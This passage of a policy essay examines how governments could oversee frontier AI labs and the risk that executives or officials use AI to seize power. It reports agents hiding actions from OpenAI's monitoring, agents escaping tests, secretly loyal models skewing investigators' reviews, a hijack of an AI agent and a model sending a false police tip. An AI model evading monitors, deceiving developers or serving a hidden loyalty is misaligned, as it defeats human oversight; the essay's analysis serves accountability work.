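A proxy agreement is stricter. The foreign owner gives the voting rights in its shares to at least three approved Americans, called proxy holders, who also sit on the board. They run the company largely as if they owned it, and they choose its managers. The owner still receives the profits, but the proxy holders need its approval only for a few major decisions, such as selling or merging the business, borrowing against its assets, dissolving it or filing for bankruptcy.

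These arrangements would be a much stronger check on a chief executive than an observer in the office. Proxy holders could dismiss a lab's chief executive and open its records to investigators. But the department can require these arrangements only because the owner is foreign and the company wants classified work. An American founder who controlled a lab through special voting shares would have to agree to give up those votes, or Congress would have to pass a new law.

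The public evidence about how well these arrangements work is patchy, since the government doesn't usually publish committee minutes or count refused visits. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Defense Department couldn't be sure its oversight of foreign-influenced contractors was sufficient. Some contractors had waited months to report foreign business transactions. One foreign-owned contractor appeared to have had access to classified information for at least six months before any protective measure was in place. In 2018 the same office reported that the department couldn't review security at about 60 per cent of cleared facilities in 2016. These findings show that the agency behind the directors often lacked the information or staff to check, though not that the directors themselves failed.

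### Monitors under foreign-investment agreements

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign takeovers and some smaller investments for threats to national security. It can allow a deal on conditions set out in a security agreement between the companies and the government. The agreement may require an approved security officer or director, outside audits, or an independent monitor. The company normally pays the monitor, but the committee must by law ensure that the monitor has no duty to act in the company's interests.

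Whether the government can veto a company's decisions depends on the agreement between them. When the Japanese firm SoftBank bought control of the phone company Sprint in 2013, the US government gained the right to approve a security director on Sprint's board and to block certain purchases of network equipment. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, became the security director. More often, monitors inspect and report, and officials decide whether to act.

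T-Mobile, which merged with Sprint, later broke its own security agreement. It failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021, and was slow to report some of the incidents. The committee announced a $60 million penalty in 2024, about three years later, and a fine that slow wouldn't stop a power grab.

Another case from 2024 is closer to the problem of an uncooperative leader. The committee fined a company $8.5 million after its majority shareholders had arranged the removal of all its independent directors, which left the post of security director vacant and the government security committee without members. The shareholders had enough votes to remove the person the agreement had placed on the board to monitor them for the government. A lab's agreement could guard against this by automatically freezing certain decisions whenever the official's seat is empty.

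US Steel is the strongest recent example. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought it in 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which lets the president veto moves such as closing plants or shifting production abroad. Within months US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary told the company that the president would block it. This shows that a government veto can work quickly, and that a security agreement can be used for purposes well beyond countering foreign threats, in this case protecting local jobs.

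### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both labs had already tried this on a smaller scale.

In OpenAI's trial, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers were accompanied by company staff and worked on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive details.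 The researchers couldn't independently reveal what it had removed.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's first continuing programme on 16 November. Besides METR and Apollo Research, the assessors are Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI oversight, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. OpenAI linked the programme to the voluntary White House accord on AI it signed in September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may see some unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and documents.

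Each group has a limited task. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in one very large training run and has a preliminary agreement for a broader test of the monitors. Transluce has about six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire studies training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

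These limits disappointed many who had welcomed Altman's promise. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors have access to Slack, where staff message one another. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

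OpenAI also approves the individual assessors in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed but didn't think it met Altman's pledge. He pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

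When the threat is a power grab, what assessors are assigned to look for matters even more than what they can access. Apollo's test for models that defy their developers could miss a model that secretly serves the chief executive, although the assessors might discover that loyalty while looking for something else. None of the assessors has the job of finding out who uses the strongest model or whether 300 agents are missing from the accounts.

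### Would officials do better than private evaluators?

Private evaluators can publish their findings, and using them doesn't give the government a new route into the lab. Apollo will produce two public reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. An official's findings might be classified and never reach the public.

An official would have advantages over a private evaluator in a hostile investigation. Lying to an official can be a crime, while lying to a private evaluator may only break a contract. Apollo, for example, can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An official could take an employee's unconfirmed account straight to the FBI.

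Officials can also be capable testers. In 2025 the Commerce Department's centre received early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and later tested the released version. The centre found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The attack could take over the computer systems the agent was using, and worked about half the time. Because this was a product test done with the company's help, it offers little evidence about how the same experts would cope with an executive who was hiding something.

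Using both would make sense if they had different employers and access to the same raw records. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that badly designed outside assessments may do more to protect companies than people. An executive could use a favourable report on how the lab's agents behave to deflect questions about his own conduct.

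### Dependence, sympathy and the next job

Any outsider in a lab will depend on the people who built its systems. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had to ask OpenAI how it had assembled the data they were studying, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts. They couldn't question the model involved. The material, about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages, was far too much to read, so they spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the AI's results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

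An official would receive more records each day than they could read. If they used the host lab's AI to review them, and that model was secretly loyal to someone inside the company, it could influence what the official noticed. A rival lab's model, or an older one from before the suspected tampering, would be safer but might be less capable of analyzing the newest systems.

Staff can explain what the records leave out, but they may be afraid to. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about talking to outsiders. Officials would need to be able to speak to anyone in private, without the company choosing whom they speak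 to or finding out afterwards.

Sympathy with the company is harder to detect. An official who spends every day with researchers may come to share their view that a rival is more dangerous than their own chief executive, or may not want to embarrass people who have been helpful. An official from an agency that wants the lab's models has a further reason to be lenient. Rotating officials would weaken these ties, but it would also replace people just as they had learned how the company works. Having two officials with overlapping terms would preserve more of that knowledge.

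The official may also hope to work for the lab one day. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after leaving the post of NSA director. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, later went to Anthropic. Demand for people with security experience then grew quickly, and Ma's count of Anthropic's counterintelligence hires more than doubled in 2026. The count doesn't show how many came directly from government, but government is where most people learn counterintelligence. None of this is evidence that anyone went easy on a future employer, but an official inside a lab would work among possible employers, many of whom could pay much more than the government.

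Existing ethics law deals with part of this. Federal employees may not work on a matter that affects a company they are negotiating with for a job. After leaving, they may not represent the company to the government on a specific matter they handled in office. Neither rule stops them from joining the company. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods to keep evaluators from taking secrets to a rival lab.

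The waiting period for an official whose job was to watch the chief executive would have to cover the host lab as well as its rivals. This restriction would make the job less attractive to the few people with the right skills, so the government might have to pay them during the wait.

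## What would classified reports reveal, and who could act on them?

The federal reporting arrangements of late 2026 could reveal that a lab's model was a dangerous hacking tool, or that its AI agents had broken out of a test. None of the published arrangements covers who inside the lab uses the strongest model, or what for. An engineer or an embedded official could volunteer that information, but several people could block it, and most of those allowed to read it would have no power to stop an executive.

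### A secret test of hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ordered the classified hacking benchmark that the NSA's director uses to designate "covered frontier models". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". It does not name anyone in Congress to receive them, and it bars using the scheme to require companies to get a licence before developing or releasing a model.

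A participating company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An executive who means to keep a model for himself would not plan a release, so that period would never start. Developers may also ask the government to assess a model still in development, but he would have no reason to do so.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that, even when the order is used for ordinary purposes, the government could miss important models if major developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short. The order left officials to define "covered frontier model" by 1 August and provided no new money.

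Reports of software flaws go to a separate clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, which the White House (2026) announced in July. A lab could use it to warn a bank that a model had found a flaw in the bank's systems. The clearinghouse coordinates repairs but has no stated role in investigating whether a lab executive had already exploited the flaw.

### Emil Michael's reporting system

The Super Intelligence Force is building a broader channel. Jay Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority or budget. It therefore can't subpoena a lab's records or fine a lab for failing to report, although the agencies its members run have their own powers.

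The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end on 12 February 2027 unless officials extend them. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, and is responsible for designing a way for labs to notify the government when something goes wrong. Ferguson leads a committee on law enforcement. Clayton said any wrongdoing would go to the FTC or the Justice Department, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

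The best public account of Michael's assignment is a White House summary of the first meeting, quoted by CNA, which lists "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". An executive who uses his company's model with his normal permissions hasn't breached, hacked or jailbroken anything. "Other issues" is broad enough to include him, but no official has publicly said that it does. The force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That phrase could also include misuse by a lab's leaders, but commissioning a study doesn't require anyone to report it.

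Technical guidance from the same week is less ambiguous. The NSA, the Commerce Department's standards institute and the agency that defends civilian networks published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's controls (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). This definition appears to exclude a case where an executive secretly diverts 300 agents to his own project, because the agents are following instructions. A model with a secret loyalty is a harder case, because it might break company rules without any new order. Even then, someone would have to recognise what had happened before reporting it.

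The guidance could still help by accident. It calls for labs to keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence and work out what their agents did, and an investigator could use the same records to find out who gave the orders.

The reporting system was unfinished in the autumn. On 17 October Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). But the first meeting had not discussed new laws or rules, and *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes the task force as concentrating on existing law. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that when the task force met again on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. Members also discussed how to get banks, energy firms and other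 critical industries to report AI-powered attacks.

### One engineer's report

Suppose an engineer discovers that three people are using most of a lab's computing power to run an unreleased model, and writes a report. The table shows where the report would go if each recipient passed it on.

| Where the report is | Who can read it | Who can hold it back | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | The author's managers, safety staff and lawyers | Any of them, or the chief executive | The board, by dismissing the executive or ending his access |
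| An agency | Officials with the right clearance and a need to know | The agency's leaders | The FBI, if there may be a crime; other agencies through contracts or a referral |
| The White House | The president, his chief of staff and the force's leaders | The president and his advisers | The president, through the agencies he directs |
| The intelligence committees | Members and cleared staff | The agency, by not briefing them; the chair, by not pursuing it | A majority, through subpoenas, hearings and control of funds |
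| The "Gang of Eight" | Eight congressional leaders, usually without staff | The president, by limiting or delaying the briefing | Individual members, mostly by pressing officials in private |

AI companies can be slow to report incidents even when nobody is hiding anything. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police while the company was testing it. Hoefer writes that Anthropic didn't notice until late September and told the police in early October. CNA reports that AI firms often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. An executive who wanted to conceal his use of a model would presumably delay disclosure even longer.

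Once the report reaches an agency, classification can keep it from the people best placed to respond. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that sets the classification rules, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The engineer's knowledge of company logs doesn't become classified because he tells an official about it, but the agency can classify its own analysis. Directors of the lab who have no clearance then couldn't read that analysis, even though the board could remove the executive faster than any court could. At a lab with a facility clearance, the chief executive must have a personnel clearance, so he may be one of the few people in the company who could see the agency's warning. The agency could avoid this by giving the independent directors an unclassified summary, if it has planned for the problem beforehand.

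If the report goes to the Super Intelligence Force, outsiders may struggle to obtain it even if nobody classifies it. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request agency records, didn't cover a task force of senior officials led by Vice President George H. W. Bush. The court reasoned that the task force had no substantial authority independent of the president. A court might well treat Clayton's force the same way. The act would cover copies at the Pentagon or the FTC, but officials could withhold classified information and trade secrets.

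Congress might not hear about the report either. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of U.S. intelligence activities. An NSA operation against a foreign hacker is plainly an intelligence activity, but a lab's report to the Pentagon about the lab's own staff probably isn't. The committees can still ask for the report if they know it exists.

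In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the Gang of Eight about a covert action, meaning a secret operation abroad that the government intends to be able to deny. The Gang of Eight are the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. Presidents have also used restricted briefings for other sensitive programmes. In one such briefing in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller learned that the NSA was collecting Americans' communications without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't evaluate the programme, because he wasn't a technician or a lawyer and wasn't allowed to consult any. He kept a copy of the letter in a safe, and the public learned of the programme from a newspaper more than two years later. A legislator given a report on an AI model under similar restrictions would probably need technical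 advice even more.

A member of Congress can reveal classified information in a speech to the chamber without being prosecuted, because the Constitution protects what legislators say there. Senator Mike Gravel did something similar in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But the chamber can discipline a member who does this, and agencies may share less with Congress afterwards.

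Which party controls Congress also matters. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate AI companies. Legislators outside the president's party have more reason to demand a report that embarrasses him. They might also scrutinize an executive who supports the president more closely than one who supports them.

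### Why keep the reports secret?

The simplest reason for secrecy is that a good report may help the next attacker. An account of how agents escaped from a test can work as instructions, and if the NSA published its hacking results, other countries would learn which of their systems American models could break into. An agency that suspects an executive also needs to secure the evidence before the executive finds out. But the Congressional Research Service points out that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems creates a target for hackers.

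Companies may also be more candid in private. Hoefer notes that a useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a prosecutor or plaintiff. The force's membership adds to this legal risk, because Ferguson sits with the officials who want the labs to be candid while his own agency investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped from tests. Company lawyers would therefore want to review any report before he received it.

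Trade secrets are another reason, because a rival could learn a lot from the details of a training run.

But most of these interests require only confidentiality, which is much less restrictive than classification. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without authority. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about digital threats, although CNA reported in November that the act was due to expire in December. Aviation reporting involves even less secrecy. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have sent confidential reports of dangerous mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the rest. The aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. An AI scheme would need the same exception, or an executive might gain protection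 by reporting his own misuse as an honest mistake.

### Deeks's two black boxes

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has worked as a White House national security lawyer, explains how secrecy weakens oversight of the government's own use of AI in defence and intelligence. Agencies already do this work out of public view, and AI adds systems whose reasoning even their users may not understand. This makes it harder for Congress, the courts and the agencies' own lawyers to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently, and to make them explain their decisions and answer for mistakes.

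A senator who reads in a classified report that a model has passed its tests can't repeat the tests. Officials may not know why the model behaved as it did. Because the company is also secretive, the senator and the officials may all be relying on it for the list of people who use the model. If an executive had tampered with that list, they could all pass on the same false information in good faith.

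Public reports would let rival labs, journalists and former employees, who far outnumber cleared officials, check a company's claims against what they know. They wouldn't automatically solve this problem, because a company can mislead the public as well. The tendency in late 2026 was towards saying less. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts were urging the Pentagon to tell the public more about its renamed AI office, as it had under the old name.

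Deeks accepts that some of this work has to stay secret. She suggests that Congress regulate the riskiest national security uses of AI with a law modelled on the covert action statute, which requires the president to approve operations and notify the intelligence committees. Presidential approval would do little against a plot that had the president's support. The duty to notify is more useful here because it could require an agency to tell both committees within days of learning that only a few people had access to a frontier model, whether or not the agency thought anyone had broken the law. Deeks proposes nothing this specific for private labs, but her argument against unchecked secrecy also applies to them.

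### How could someone with a clearance report the executive?

An engineer with a clearance can still go to the FBI, which is the simplest way to report unclassified facts. A 2016 law protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. But the engineer has to suspect a crime to be protected, and an executive who hoards a model may not have committed one.

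Classified information is much riskier to share. Someone who gives it to a journalist can face up to ten years in prison for each offence under the Espionage Act, even if the information reveals serious wrongdoing. In 2018, a court sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to more than five years for sending one report to a news site.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 and later laws set out the lawful route to Congress for employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies. They take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside the government. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and send it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the whistleblower may approach the committees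 directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on handling secrets.

The channel for reporting urgent concerns is better suited to exposing government insiders than company insiders, because an urgent concern must normally involve a serious problem with an intelligence activity of the federal government. An official the NSA had placed in a lab could report that fellow officials were using the lab's model to spy on politicians. If the same official found the lab's chief executive doing the same, the complaint might fall outside the definition.

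Employees of defence contractors can also tell the Pentagon's inspector general or a member of Congress about lawbreaking connected with a defence contract, or about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If the company punishes them for it, they can eventually sue. Intelligence staff and contractors have no comparable right to sue over most reprisals. The law forbids the reprisals but leaves enforcement to the president, so it offers little protection to someone whose complaint is about the president. Agencies may not revoke a clearance in retaliation either, but judges are reluctant to examine the reasons for a revocation.

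### The complaint of August 2019

On 12 August 2019, an intelligence officer complained to Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, that President Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. Atkinson found the complaint credible and sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. Maguire had seven days to give it to the congressional intelligence committees. Instead, he consulted White House lawyers because the complaint described a presidential phone call. He then consulted the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that he didn't have to send the complaint because the call wasn't an intelligence activity under his authority.

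Atkinson disagreed, and on 9 September he told the House intelligence committee that a complaint existed, but not what it contained. The committee's chairman issued a subpoena, newspapers reported parts of the story, and the House opened an impeachment inquiry. The committees received the complaint on 25 September, 44 days after the officer filed it.

The channel worked in that Congress got a credible complaint about the most powerful person in the government, and the officer didn't have to leak classified information. But the people who held the complaint back had consulted the office of the person it accused. It took an unusually stubborn inspector general, a hostile House majority and press coverage to get it released. Trump dismissed the inspector general, Atkinson, the following April.

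Congress has since broadened the definition of an urgent concern and made the inspector general the only executive branch official who may decide what counts as one, so the Justice Department's argument would be harder to use today. But a later case suggests delays are still possible. In May 2025, an intelligence official filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, but congressional leaders didn't see it until February 2026. Her office called the allegations baseless and attributed the delay partly to the complaint's unusually sensitive contents. The president can also replace inspectors general, and he dismissed about 17 from other agencies in January 2025.

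An AI complaint could meet a similar obstacle. Clayton is the Director of National Intelligence and also chairs the force that deals with the labs. If an official reported that members of the force were getting exclusive access to a model, the complaint would go to him on its way to Congress. A six-week delay could also do more harm than it did in 2019. If a lab were quickly replacing its researchers with AI, the engineers who could confirm the complaint might have left before the committees read it.

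### Reporting to California instead

California offers an alternative that doesn't depend on the president. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of such risks from internal use of their models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

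The state keeps these reports confidential and exempts them from public records requests. Officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an anonymized annual summary. A state legislator could therefore see an incident report without a federal clearance, and a president who wanted to suppress it would also have to persuade California officials.

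The law would not cover most of what an ambitious executive might do. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If an executive closely directs a model as it plans his takeover, the model has human oversight, so that last condition would not be met. A critical safety incident can include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, which might cover a secret loyalty if testers detected it.

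The whistleblower rules address the problem more directly. A developer may not punish safety staff for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses. A board could therefore see a report accusing the chief executive without him seeing it, whereas the federal rules could let him see such a report without the board seeing it.

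These special protections cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who noticed the missing computing power might not qualify, though older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a crime. The attorney general can seek at most $1 million for each violation, which is trivial for a frontier lab. The federal government's campaign against state AI laws could weaken or remove SB 53.

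Unclassified federal reports could fill some of the gaps. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. During that development, an automated workforce could build a secret loyalty into its successor. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would have the defense secretary set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Congress could add a question to either proposal about who may use an unreleased model and who has approved it. The answer needn't contain classified information, so a state attorney general, a congressional committee and the lab's own directors could all read it.

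## Would closer state involvement hand the same power to officials?

Closer state involvement could give officials the same power, because much of what makes an overseer effective would also help someone planning a power grab. An official who can inspect a lab's strongest model may be able to use it, and an agency that can stop a dishonest executive can also threaten an honest one. State insiders could gain power over frontier AI in five ways: using the models themselves, pressuring the companies, removing the companies' ability to refuse, merging development into one government project, and keeping all of this secret.

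The events of 2026 provide some evidence about each. None of these events was a power grab, since nobody used AI to take political power outside the law, and the government gave security reasons for most of what it did. But the Pentagon and one of the leading labs fought openly over who decides what a model may do, and their lawsuits produced an unusually good public record.

### Overseers who become users

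An agency needs access to a model to test it, and after seeing what the model can do, the agency may want to keep using it. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to maintain "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry so that their staff could use the most advanced models "without delay". Later that summer, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." The NSA also decides which models count as covered frontier models, so it would be both an examiner and a customer.

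Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a service that the company runs, install a version on government computers, or receive a model only for security testing. A company that runs the service can keep its own record of what officials ask for, but it may see nothing if the model runs on government computers.

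Anthropic sees very little of how the military uses Claude Gov, its model for national security customers. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a safeguard that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't intervene. The company's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but it had no technical means of enforcing them. A few officials could therefore have used the model to plan a political campaign or search for compromising facts about an opponent without the company noticing. The best evidence would have been in the government's logs, and an official who controlled those logs could have hidden the misuse, just as a chief executive could if he controlled his company's logs.

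Nothing Kosiba said suggests a plot. He spoke in public, and he said people would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. According to officials who spoke to the New York Times, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and its ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. That is the agency's ordinary work. The NSA didn't have exclusive access either. DiMolfetta reported in June that Anthropic was extending early access to about 150 more organisations across more than 15 countries. The June memorandum also directs agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, which suggests that officials were often behind the public.

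The danger would grow if labs stopped releasing their best models. Anthropic withheld the first version of Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability, and a lab with a much stronger model would have more reason to do the same. If an intelligence agency kept its access while other outsiders lost theirs, only some officials and company staff could use the model. A president could then choose loyal officials to operate it and wouldn't need anyone at the company to join the plot.

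### Leverage over the companies

A lab needs contracts, export licences, building permits and foreign staff, and officials can make all of these harder to get. An official who wanted something improper from a lab, such as private access for a political ally, could delay a licence or open an investigation and leave the company to infer what he wanted, without putting an order in writing.

The best evidence of such pressure comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI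 contract the department signed should permit "any lawful use", so the demand extended beyond Anthropic.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and other company representatives. According to an account the government doesn't dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The supply-chain label is meant for suppliers who might enable sabotage or spying, so it is hard to reconcile with the department considering Claude important enough to compel its supply.

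Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Yet Hegseth's department had earlier given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when the restrictions were already in place.

Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond and had broken the law it used to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models and had conceded that Claude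 was no riskier than any other AI whose workings outsiders can't inspect, so its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

According to Fortune (2026), Justice Department lawyers told the court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them. If testing can't reliably find a secret loyalty, a military buyer has good reason to care about the intentions of the people who trained the model. But Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. She also made clear that the department was free to choose another supplier, but punishing the company far beyond that choice was unlawful.

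The dispute shows that senior officials will use security powers against a lab that publicly disagrees with them, but not that they wanted to carry out either of the uses Anthropic had banned. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that act without human involvement. The military later said that people made the final decisions when it used AI in the conflict with Iran (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Officials could sincerely mean this and still object to a supplier setting the limits. Their successors might have different intentions, though, and would inherit a contract that allowed every lawful use.

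### The order that took two models offline

Export controls gave the government an even faster way to pressure a lab. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter that put Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export control. Anthropic said it could no longer let foreign nationals use either model, even inside the United States, and therefore had to disable both for all customers. The company presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

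The reported reason was a security problem. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told White House officials that his staff could get round Fable 5's safeguards and extract information about cyberattacks. If so, officials had a plausible reason to act quickly. The government later lifted the restrictions, and there is no evidence that anyone used the order to get private access or political help from Anthropic.

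One letter was enough to shut down a frontier lab's newest products, without a new law or a prior court ruling. An official with worse motives could send a similar letter and offer to withdraw it in return for a favour. The company might find it hard to prove in court that the letter and the favour were linked, because most export decisions involve genuine security questions.

The order also disrupted the government's own work. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, which makes it unlikely that the order was part of a coordinated plan to concentrate AI in the hands of the intelligence agencies. Departments wanted different things, which made the government clumsier but also made it harder for one official to control everything.

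In October, Emil Michael threatened more openly to use such powers. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he promised to use export controls and other executive tools to check AI companies that didn't cooperate with the government. Cooperation could mean fixing a dangerous model or reporting a break-in, and regulators sometimes need to make threats to get it. But Michael had also negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon and written the memorandum that justified the designation, and he was designing the Super Intelligence Force's system for reporting incidents. A lab deciding whether to report an incident to him would have to consider that he might use the report in a contract dispute.

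### Companies as a check on the state

Officials have long depended on private firms for surveillance, and this can protect citizens. In "Surveillance Intermediaries" (2018), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook restrain the government because they hold the data it wants. They have reasons to resist, since they want customers to trust them and some of their leaders and staff care about privacy. They can refuse to hand over data without a formal legal demand, contest demands in court, build products that make surveillance harder, and campaign for stricter limits on surveillance. Their resistance also helps courts and Congress check surveillance, because judges hear from someone other than the government and legislators learn of disputes that officials might have kept quiet.

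In 2016, Apple refused the FBI's demand to write software to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI dropped the case after someone else got into the phone, so the courts never made a final ruling on whether Apple had to help.

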